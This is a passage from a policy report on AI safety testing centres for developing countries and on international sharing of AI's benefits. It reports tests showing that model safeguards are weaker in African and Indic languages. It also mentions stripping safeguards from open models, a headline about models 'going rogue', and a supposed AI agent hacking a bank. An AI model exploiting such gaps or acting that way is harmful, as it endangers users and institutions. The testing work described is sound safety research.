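| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 19.0 | 46.8 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 49.0 | 79.6 | 30.6 | 35.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 43.8 | 8.4 |

Tiny Aya Global beats Llama 3.1 8B by less than four points in English, so a buyer might treat them as equals, but it leads by almost 17 points in the African languages. The gap between English and African-language scores is smallest for the two commercial models and largest for small models that anyone can download. Dias considers downloadable models especially valuable to developing countries because they are cheaper to adapt, so these countries may be most likely to run the models that most need local testing.

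The top score may be biased, because OpenAI made both the winning model and the grader. In the safety institutes' exercise on ten languages, Vij and colleagues chose a grader from a different model family to avoid this kind of bias. Azime and colleagues had people check a sample of the grades, but the large gaps further down the table are still stronger evidence than the ranking at the top.

They also found that models often failed to help with a harmful request only because the answer was garbled or incomplete. A test that counted every unhelpful answer as a refusal would record these failures as safe behaviour. The safety institutes saw a similar effect when they tested agents in Farsi.

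Vij and colleagues found smaller gaps than Azime and colleagues did. In the nine languages other than English, safeguards came within about 10–15% of the English results. In Kiswahili, however, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on some kinds of harm. Both models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages. These results come from single runs of two fairly old models, and some answers were hard to grade. When asked in Telugu about a man in Yokohama, one model switched to English and described the actress Reese Witherspoon.

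Testing only in a country's most widely spoken language may not be enough. *IndicSafe* (2026) found that several well-known models gave safe answers less often in Odia, Gujarati and Kannada than in Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. An overall average can hide such a weakness. If a chatbot blocks 99% of 900 dangerous requests in English and 60% of 100 in Odia, its combined rate is still about 95%. An audit report should therefore give a separate result for each language.

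The UN's scientific panel addressed this problem in a November 2026 brief on capacity-building. According to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the Panel found large performance gaps in many underrepresented languages, and safeguards that are easier to bypass in some of them. It sees test sets made with native speakers as a way for countries to check for these problems themselves. The Panel also concluded that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models, and that applications for specific tasks in health and agriculture have already brought documented benefits. Such applications are also easier to test than a general chatbot, because the tester knows what they are supposed to do.

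### What a modest testing centre needs

A small centre would need software engineers, a statistician, people who know the sectors it covers, and a lawyer. It could hire native speakers for short periods to write questions and grade answers.

A testing centre's computing needs depend on whether the model is open. A closed model runs on the developer's machines, so the centre pays only for its queries. Dias estimates that the centre would need at least four to eight GPUs to test a medium or large open model, while the largest models could need dozens. As a guide to the cost, Dias cites HELM, a broad set of tests from Stanford University that covered 30 models. Queries to the closed models cost about $38,000, and testing the open ones took 19,500 GPU-hours, or about 100 days on eight GPUs.

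The centre could start with a public set of test questions such as AfriGuard, which has about 1,000 requests in each language. It should add questions of its own and keep them secret, since developers can train their models on anything public.

The centre would also need terms of access. Anyone with an account can query a commercial chatbot, but a developer might suspend an account that sends hundreds of dangerous requests. The centre should ask for permission to send them, the same version and settings that local customers get, notice of changes, and the right to publish its results. Governments mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, according to the UN Panel's July report, as quoted in Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them*. Records of real conversations are harder to obtain. Dias points out that American law bars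 companies from giving users' messages to foreign authorities, even in anonymised form, unless a treaty or similar agreement allows it. The centre may find it easier to ask the local hospital or bank that uses the product for its records.

Finally, somebody must be able to act on the results. A simple rule would bar public bodies from buying an AI product for a critical use until it has passed the centre's tests. Regulators that already license banks or clinics could set similar rules for private buyers.

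The budget below is only illustrative. The figures for computing and queries come from Dias, and the rest are assumptions.

| Item | Basis | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | 12 people at $40,000 each | $480,000 |
| Rented computing | Google Cloud's most powerful GPUs, three months at $64,000 | $192,000 |
| Queries to closed models | The cost of HELM | $38,000 |
| Native speakers | Five languages, three people each, three months at $1,500 | $67,500 |
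| Security, premises and legal advice | 30% of the above | $233,000 |
| **Total** | | **about $1 million** |

This is about half of India's initial allocation and less than 2% of the British institute's budget. If the centre had to double salaries to stop its staff from emigrating, the total would rise to about $1.6 million. Even at the lower salary, staff cost two and a half times as much as computing, so a donor who gave only computing credits would not cover the largest expense. Testing AI agents could also cost much more, because they use many more tokens per task.

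A budget of this size would not cover audits of frontier developers, since a single AAL-1 audit could use more than half of it. The centre would do better to test the products that local people use.

### What existing projects have found

Singapore has the most developed example. Its technology regulator and the AI Verify Foundation, which promotes AI testing, ran an assurance pilot in 2025. Dias reports that the pilot paired 17 organisations using AI, from ten industries, with 16 specialist testers. In one pairing, a testing firm based in Canada and Sweden worked with a Taiwanese company that sells recruitment AI, and they adapted international testing standards to Southeast Asian requirements.

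The pilot showed the value of testing the whole product as well as the model, and found that acceptable error rates differ sharply between clinics and customer service chatbots. Testing the product also helps importing countries because the hospital or bank that uses it is subject to local law and can let testers in, even if the developer abroad ignores them.

The foundation also offers Moonshot, free testing software that the safety institutes used for their language tests. A new centre could use it instead of writing its own.

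The Indian civil society group Tattle wanted to test how models handle hate speech and sexual crimes in Hindi. It brought together social workers, journalists, researchers and people from affected communities to adapt an international set of questions and write new ones. The main result was a better test rather than a safety score for any model. The participants produced just over 1,000 prompts and identified where the international framework did not fit India.

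The African work also produced fixes. Azime and colleagues trained a small filter that spotted dangerous requests about as well as models up to 30 times its size, so a clinic with little computing power could run it. They also retrained an open model, Tiny Aya Earth, on their data. Its score for telling harmful from harmless requests in African languages rose from 75.5% to 86.8%. The score counts both false alarms and missed dangers. With an open model, local researchers can fix a fault without waiting for the developer. But the project received money from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, while testing Google's models, so a public testing centre would need more varied funding.

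There is less evidence from Latin America. Somos Civic Lab is developing exercises in which officials and affected communities learn about AI, look for its faults together and invite developers to fix those faults. Dias describes the method but gives no results.

Language projects may soon have more money and data. In September 2026, 60 organisations, including frontier developers and governments, set a five-year goal of helping more than three billion people use AI in their own languages, according to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026). Their joint commitment, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, calls for open language data and for benchmarks that developers actually use. Better data should improve the products, but testers would still need their own private questions.

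### Own tests, a regional centre or foreign audits?

A country that relies on foreign audits gets evidence it could not gather itself, such as whether a developer protects its models from theft. It pays little or nothing for this. But the auditor may never have tested the models in the country's languages, and the host government can cut off access, as nearly happened to Britain in September.

Testing AI at home lets a country choose which questions to ask and when. This suits India, which has a large market and many engineers, better than Barbados, where it might be impossible to find a dozen specialists.

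A regional centre would be a good compromise for countries that share languages. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda do not need three separate Kiswahili test sets. Southeast Asia already has a common benchmark, SEA-HELM, which covers several of the region's languages, and its governments have agreed on a template for assessing AI risks. If ten countries each paid $300,000 a year, a shared centre would have $3 million, three times the budget above, and each country would pay less than a third of what its own centre would cost. But the members would have to agree on what counts as harm, and the host country might get its own products tested first. Publishing results by language and letting each government set its own pass mark would reduce both problems.

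The options work best together. Foreign auditors could examine the developer, the regional centre could test the model in shared languages, and each country could check the finished product where people use it. Even the smallest country would need two or three people of its own who could read a foreign report and notice what was missing.

### The small buyer's problem

If a country's customers bring a developer $5 million a year out of $20 billion in total revenue, the country accounts for 0.025% of its sales. If the government demanded expensive tests, the developer could leave with little loss of revenue, while local hospitals that depended on its product would have to replace it. Dias also identifies a diplomatic risk. The EU's AI rules provoked American threats of tariffs, and a country that relies on foreign aid would find such threats much harder to resist.

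Buying jointly would help, since 15 such countries would together be worth $75 million a year to the developer. A government can also make its demands of local companies that use AI, which can't leave as easily as the developer can. It can choose open models for work where it needs to inspect everything.

Mia Mottley of Barbados wants sales of AI models to include the buyer's right to cut off a model in an emergency. allAfrica reports that she also thinks a developer should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank. Nationnews' *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) reported in July that American lawmakers want their own government to be able to order dangerous AI tools switched off. The two powers could conflict. An American order might switch off a model that a Barbadian hospital was using safely, much as June's export controls led Anthropic to disable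 two models for everyone. Buyers therefore also need protection against a sudden loss of service.

A ministry can already disconnect a model that runs on the developer's computers by cancelling the digital keys that link it to the ministry's systems. If the ministry runs a downloaded model, it can shut down its own copy but not anyone else's. Its contract should let it stop paying when it disconnects, and could specify a test result, such as a certain failure rate in the local language, that would let it disconnect and stop paying without penalty. The government would need a law or the developer's help to stop private users from using the model.

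The right to switch off a model is useful only if the buyer can manage without it. A hospital that relies on AI to manage its appointments and records might leave a dangerous system running because stopping it would be worse. The hospital should keep a second system or a paper procedure ready, and practise using it.

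## How could the benefits of AI be shared between countries?

A country can test every AI product it imports and still gain little from AI. Its clinics may be unable to afford the products, its programmers may lack the computers to adapt them, and the profits may all go abroad. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three remedies: sharing the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the money AI earns.

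According to Dennis and colleagues, some supporters of benefit sharing want to reduce poverty, others want poorer countries to control their own technology, and governments that host leading developers may want allies and customers. These aims can conflict. For example, a free American chatbot might help Kenyan farmers while making Kenya more dependent on an American company.

### What could countries share?

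Finished models are the easiest thing to share, because one company can serve customers almost anywhere. By January 2025, people in most countries could open an account with ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. But the UN's telecommunications agency estimates that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. Dennis and colleagues calculated that a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription would cost at least 20% of the average income in a low-income country. Microsoft estimates that about 25% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in late 2025, compared with 14% in the Global South.

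Computing power is concentrated, with most of the world's GPU clusters in the United States. A poor country would find it very hard to make its own GPUs, because single companies dominate crucial steps, as ASML does with the machines that print advanced chips. Dennis and colleagues think developing countries have a better chance of entering chip assembly or running data centres.

Chips are of little use without skilled people and suitable data. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers who had trained in India stayed there. Many governments also lack expertise. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) reports that 59% of UN members, and 84% of the least developed countries, had no national AI strategy in 2024.

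Giving more countries a say in AI's rules would take few resources, but rich countries have mostly kept that say for themselves. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN count of which countries had joined seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. The G7 countries, with 9% of the world's people, had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none. The UN's dialogue in July 2026 was much more inclusive, but poorer countries may need support to keep attending, such as money from the trust fund that Finlay proposes.

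Income from AI goes first to the owners of AI companies and to the governments that tax them. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $132 billion in 2025, though much of it came from advertising. The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people lived on less than $3 a day that year. Money is the most flexible benefit to share, since recipients can spend it on AI or on something they need more.

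### What would a fair share be?

"Equitable" can mean at least three things, which lead to very different results. Suppose a donor has 130 AI chips to give away. Country A has 60 million people and 240 chips, Country B has 30 million people and 30 chips, and Country C has 10 million people and none.

| Rule | Country A | Country B | Country C | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share per person | 78 | 39 | 13 | 0 |
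| Priority to the worst off | 0 | 90 | 40 | 0 |
| Guaranteed minimum of 50 chips | 0 | 20 | 50 | 60 |

Equal shares give most of the chips to the country that already has the most. Under the priority rule, the donor helps whichever country has the fewest chips per person, and all three countries end up with four chips per million people. The guaranteed minimum uses fewer than 80 chips and leaves the rest for another purpose.

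The best rule for sharing probably depends on the benefit. A guaranteed minimum suits computing power, because a testing centre needs about as many GPUs in a country of one million people as in one of 50 million. It also suits the use of models, where the minimum could be an affordable basic service in a person's own language. Priority to the worst off makes more sense for income, since an extra dollar matters most to the poorest. It also suits data and training, because the languages and places that have the least of them would gain the most. An equal vote for each country is the simplest way to share a say in the rules, though it gives a citizen of Barbados far more weight than a citizen of India.

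The UN has leaned towards a minimum. Its advisory body on AI wanted a global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide". Dennis and colleagues treat two questions as unsettled: whether to aim for a minimum, and who should distribute the benefits in a country with weak institutions.

### The Global Fund, computing pools and other programmes

The proposed Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building would pay for a minimum level of AI capacity. The UN report places countries in five tiers, from those with unreliable electricity and few AI experts to those that develop frontier models. In the lowest two tiers, private investors can rarely expect a good return. The report therefore suggests using aid, philanthropy or the country's own taxes to pay for a small amount of local computing, supplemented by cloud services. More advanced countries could rely more on loans and investment.

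Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* lists several ways to raise and spend the money. Development banks could share the cost of projects. Lenders could cancel a country's debt if it agreed to spend on AI capacity instead. The fund could sell bonds, spend the proceeds now and repay investors as donors honour their pledges. Gavi, a nonprofit that buys vaccines for poorer countries, has raised money through similar bonds since 2006. Another option is to pay grants only when a country reaches agreed results, but this could favour countries that already have the staff to reach them.

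In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion, which he called "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company" (UN Geneva, 2026). Split equally among the roughly 40 least developed countries, this would give each about $75 million. That could fund a modest testing centre for decades, but not a large data centre.

The proposed Global AI Fund has moved slowly. In a speech in Shanghai in July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI could widen inequality without international cooperation, as Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports. He also said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. In late November, allAfrica still described the fund as a proposal. A related network for sharing expertise is further along, since more than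 20 countries had nominated centres for it by July.

Participants at the Bridgetown summit in November proposed regional pools of GPUs, which governments, businesses and philanthropies would set up together, Xinhua reports. Pooling saves money because countries rarely all need their chips at the same time. If ten countries each need 100 chips for a fifth of the time, their average demand is 200. A pool of 300 might serve them with some queuing, while separate centres would need 1,000. India already rents out tens of thousands of GPUs to researchers and start-ups at subsidised prices. A regional pool would need rules to stop the host country from putting its own users first, and its access to the best chips would depend on American export policy.

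Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and companies, started at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It pays for AI that serves the public, including open data and software. It began with commitments of about $400 million and aimed to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Such a partnership can act without waiting for every UN member to agree, but countries outside it have less influence over what it funds.

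Open-weight models, which people can download, spread without a fund. Dennis and colleagues report that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. The supplier can't take back a downloaded copy, so these models suit countries that fear depending on a supplier. But users need chips to run them, and the safeguards in small open models have performed particularly badly in African languages.

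Company programmes have often been larger than public ones. In 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya, including a laboratory for local entrepreneurs. In 2023 Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed £80 million to AI for African development. The Export-Import Bank of the United States approved less than $8 million in financing for poorer countries to buy American AI between January 2020 and September 2023.

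Companies can also charge less in poorer countries. In early 2025, Dennis and colleagues knew of no leading developer that did this. That August, OpenAI launched a cheaper plan in India for 399 rupees a month, less than $5, and later offered it free for a year. Such offers help users immediately and win customers for the company, but the company can end them at any time.

### The Windfall Clause

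A company may find it easier to promise money before it has earned it. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI developers make a binding promise to give away part of any extremely large future profits. The share would rise as profits grew relative to the world economy. As with income tax, each rate would apply only to the profit in its bracket.

Their example is a company that makes $5 trillion in 2060, when the world's output is $268 trillion. Both figures are in 2010 dollars.

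| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| **Total** | | **$5,000 billion** | **$488.12 billion** |

The company would give away just under 10% of its profit and keep more than $4.5 trillion.

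O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing the Clause early is cheap. Assuming a 1% chance that the company ever earns enough to trigger it, and discounting future payments by 10% a year, they put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. By the same reasoning, it gets harder to persuade companies to sign as AI improves and such large profits become more likely. If the chance were 10%, the expected cost would be about $6.5 billion, and higher still if the profits were expected sooner.

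The Clause would raise little at today's profits. Its threshold, 0.1% of world output, was about $117 billion in 2025. Even if all of Alphabet's $132 billion profit had counted, the company would have owed 1% of the $15 billion above the threshold, or $150 million, which is 5% of the Global Fund's target. The Clause is best seen as insurance in case a few companies come to earn a large share of the world's income.

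Governments could tax such profits instead, which O'Keefe and colleagues accept might be better overall. But a company can sign the Clause without waiting for a parliament to pass a law, and the money can go abroad, whereas governments spend most of their taxes at home. *Democratising AI* (2023) also gives a moral reason to share the profits, since AI companies make money from training data that people produced over centuries.

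The Clause would be hard to enforce because a company might move profits into a subsidiary or find a loophole in the contract, so somebody would have to audit its accounts. Shareholders might also object. O'Keefe and colleagues think American law would allow the promise, because courts judge such decisions by what managers knew at the time. They compare the promise to the share options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which looked reasonable then and later earned him over $5.3 billion. The comparison is weaker if the company already expects a windfall when it makes the promise.

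No major developer appears to have adopted the Clause. OpenAI came closest by capping investors' returns, with any excess to go to its nonprofit parent. Dennis and colleagues found no other company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to share profits above a threshold. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and the nonprofit received about 26% of the company's shares instead. The nonprofit will gain if OpenAI does well, but it doesn't have to spend the money in poorer countries.

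### What Gavi and COVAX delivered

An organisation would have to distribute the money from a windfall or a global fund, and vaccine distribution is the best test of whether a nonprofit can do this. Gavi, founded in 2000, brings together governments, UN agencies, vaccine makers and the Gates Foundation. It buys vaccines in bulk for many countries at once, which lowers prices and gives manufacturers a reason to produce more. Recipient governments have seats on its board and pay a growing share of the cost as their countries' incomes rise. Gavi has helped vaccinate more than a billion children.

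COVAX, which Gavi ran with the World Health Organization and another vaccine nonprofit, had a much harder job. It began in April 2020 and aimed to deliver two billion doses of Covid-19 vaccine by the end of 2021. It planned to supply participating countries equally at first, each with enough for 20% of its people, and then to give priority to the countries most at risk.

COVAX's first free Covid vaccine doses reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, 11 weeks after Britain began vaccinating. By the end of that year, COVAX had delivered fewer than one billion doses, and under 10% of people in low-income countries had received at least one dose. By the time it closed in December 2023, it had supplied nearly two billion doses to 146 countries and territories. It saved many lives, 2.7 million in the poorer countries it served by one estimate, but most of the doses came after the first and most dangerous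 year of shortages.

Poorer countries waited for COVID-19 vaccines mainly because richer ones had ordered first. Wealthy governments began signing contracts with manufacturers in spring 2020, when COVAX had little money. By November they had reserved about half of all doses on order, though they had about 14% of the world's people. COVAX also relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and India restricted vaccine exports in March 2021 as its own infections rose. Rich countries later donated spare doses, but many were close to their expiry dates. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mostly for this reason.

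AI models differ from vaccines because a developer can serve another country without reducing anyone else's supply. Chips are more like vaccines, since each chip can be in only one place. A distributor of computing power should therefore have cash before a shortage starts, and contracts with several suppliers that guarantee its place in the queue. Export bans can cut off access to models as well. In June 2026, the American government's controls on Anthropic's models cut off foreign customers even more suddenly than India's export restrictions had cut off COVAX.

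A distributor also has to turn promises into money. The table compares some targets with what followed.

| Programme | Target | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI | $3 billion | Still a proposal in November 2026 |
| Current AI | $2.5 billion over five years | About $400 million committed at its launch |
| Gavi, 2026–2030 | $11.9 billion | More than $9 billion pledged by June 2025 |
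| COVAX | Two billion doses by the end of 2021 | Under one billion by then, and nearly two billion by the end of 2023 |
| UN target for foreign aid | 0.7% of each donor's national income | Five of 31 OECD countries gave more than this in 2023 |

Donors' commitments to Gavi and Current AI began as promises, which a new government can cancel. The United States said in 2025 that it would stop funding Gavi. An AI fund should publish the cash it has received alongside the pledges, so that countries don't hire staff based on money that may never arrive.

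### Offering benefits in exchange for audits

Supporters of audits could use AI's benefits as an incentive for countries to accept them. The best-known bargain of this kind is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In return, members commit to helping one another develop peaceful nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons for now but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

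Almost every country joined the treaty, and trade helped to sustain the bargain. In 1992 the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to supply only countries that let inspectors check all their nuclear material. The exporters weakened this rule in 2008 by making an exception for India, which had never joined. The nuclear powers still have thousands of weapons, and Dennis and colleagues note that the inequality between members has become more contentious.

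In an AI version, a country might let outsiders audit its developers and large data centres in return for chips or access to advanced models. But the countries that most need these benefits have no frontier developers to audit. Kenya, for example, could not let inspectors into OpenAI in return for GPUs. The offer would work better with countries that could soon have frontier developers. Dennis and colleagues mention companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates that are trying to reach the frontier. The United States and China already have chips and models, so other countries would have to offer them something else, such as customers.

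The plan by Trager and colleagues to certify countries relies on trade. It would work in four steps:

1. Countries agree minimum safety standards for civilian AI.
2. An International AI Organization checks whether each country enforces them. It certifies countries, while national regulators deal with the companies.
3. Members ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to export AI chips to those countries.
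4. To keep its own certificate, each member may have to put these bans into law.

A common weakness of sanctions is that each country would like the others to bear the cost. The fourth step addresses this because a member that ignored the bans could lose its own access to the market. The plan also keeps foreign inspectors out of the developers' offices, which could make it more acceptable to the American government. Poorer countries could ask the new organisation to monitor companies for them, and it or a separate body would spread safe AI technology and its benefits.

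A similar approach worked for the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, members restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed out, and eventually every UN member joined. Restrictions on products made with AI would be harder to enforce, because a customs officer cannot tell which AI model helped to design a car, while a laboratory can detect ozone-destroying chemicals in a refrigerator. It would be more practical to start with AI services and chips, whose suppliers are easier to identify.

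The plan also depends on who joins first. A country has a strong reason to seek a certificate if members buy 60% of its AI exports, but it can ignore them if they buy only 5%. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group could start and then expand. If the United States stayed out, however, members that followed the rules would have to give up American AI, which few could do soon.

President Macron's idea of making the Paris Call a condition of market access is simpler. A government could apply it to a single developer without judging its entire home country, and the EU could do so without a new organisation. If the developer left, local users would again bear part of the harm. A government should ask for an accepted audit report as well as a signature.

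Governments of large markets could set conditions for existing frontier developers, while offers of chips and access could influence countries that might soon have a frontier developer. Neither is a good reason to withhold basic help. Taking a diagnostic tool away from a clinic in Malawi because the country's government rejected a treaty would not make any frontier model safer.

### Could sharing be unnecessary or harmful?

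The case for leaving benefit-sharing to the market is fairly strong for chatbots. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes the spread of technology through markets from deliberate sharing. ChatGPT has reached most countries through the market, without a treaty. Prices have fallen quickly, and OpenAI has cut its prices in India to win customers. Companies have their own reasons to reach new users. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Bridgetown summit that AI needed to spread faster in the Global South, and his company would profit if it did.

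Markets have not closed the gap in AI use between the Global North and Global South so far. By Microsoft's estimates, the share of working-age people using generative AI rose from 22.9% to 24.7% in the Global North during 2025, and from 13.1% to 14.1% in the Global South. Use grew at a similar rate in both, but from a higher base in the North, so the gap widened from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points. Companies also have little reason to serve people who can't pay or get online. Dennis and colleagues cite a study in sub-Saharan Africa in which 47% of people in cities had internet access, compared with 12% in rural areas.

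Access to AI doesn't guarantee a benefit. UNIN, the UN's innovation network, reports that the UN scientific panel found that expertise and relevant data matter as well as computing power. Donors would get more for their money by funding rural internet connections, support for less widely spoken languages, and training than by subsidising chatbots that companies already give away.

The spread of dangerous abilities is a more serious worry. Criminals might misuse a model that was shared to help clinics, and nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. The risk depends greatly on what countries share. Sharing money, internet cables or a tool that only recognises crop diseases adds little risk. The developer of a powerful general model can keep the weights and let people use it over the internet, so that it can still block misuse.

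Sharing chips carries a moderate risk of misuse. A pool of 300 chips would need almost 12 years to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, so a small regional pool could not secretly produce a frontier model. But someone might be able to use it to retrain an open model and remove its safeguards, so the pool's operator should know who its users are and check unusually large jobs.

Dennis and colleagues explain that a country guaranteed a share of AI's benefits has less to lose by coming second in a race between countries, and may take fewer risks to win. But if the leader shares the technology itself, this could speed up the race, because a country that was too far behind to compete might decide to try. Sharing income avoids this problem better than sharing training methods, although a government could still spend the money on chips.

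Recipients have most reason to worry about becoming dependent on the donor. If a government runs its tax office on a donated model, the donor could threaten to stop the service unless the government votes a certain way at the UN. Dennis and colleagues describe an even more cynical version, in which a powerful country restricts a technology that would have spread anyway, then offers to relax the restriction in return for concessions. Conditions can also limit what recipients learn. Under the Kyoto climate agreement, some projects to transfer green technology came with patent terms that made it hard for recipients to adapt what they received.

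Recipients can protect themselves to some extent. They can ask for money or equipment up front and insist on long notice before a service ends. They can also get better terms by using the rivalry between the United States and China, which both want other countries to adopt their AI.

Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with digital infrastructure and AI tools for specific problems in health, farming and public services. These carry less risk, and countries do not need to settle every question about fairness first. Infrastructure would also be the hardest benefit for a donor to take back. If an AI company withdraws from a country, the next supplier can still use the cables and employ the trained engineers.
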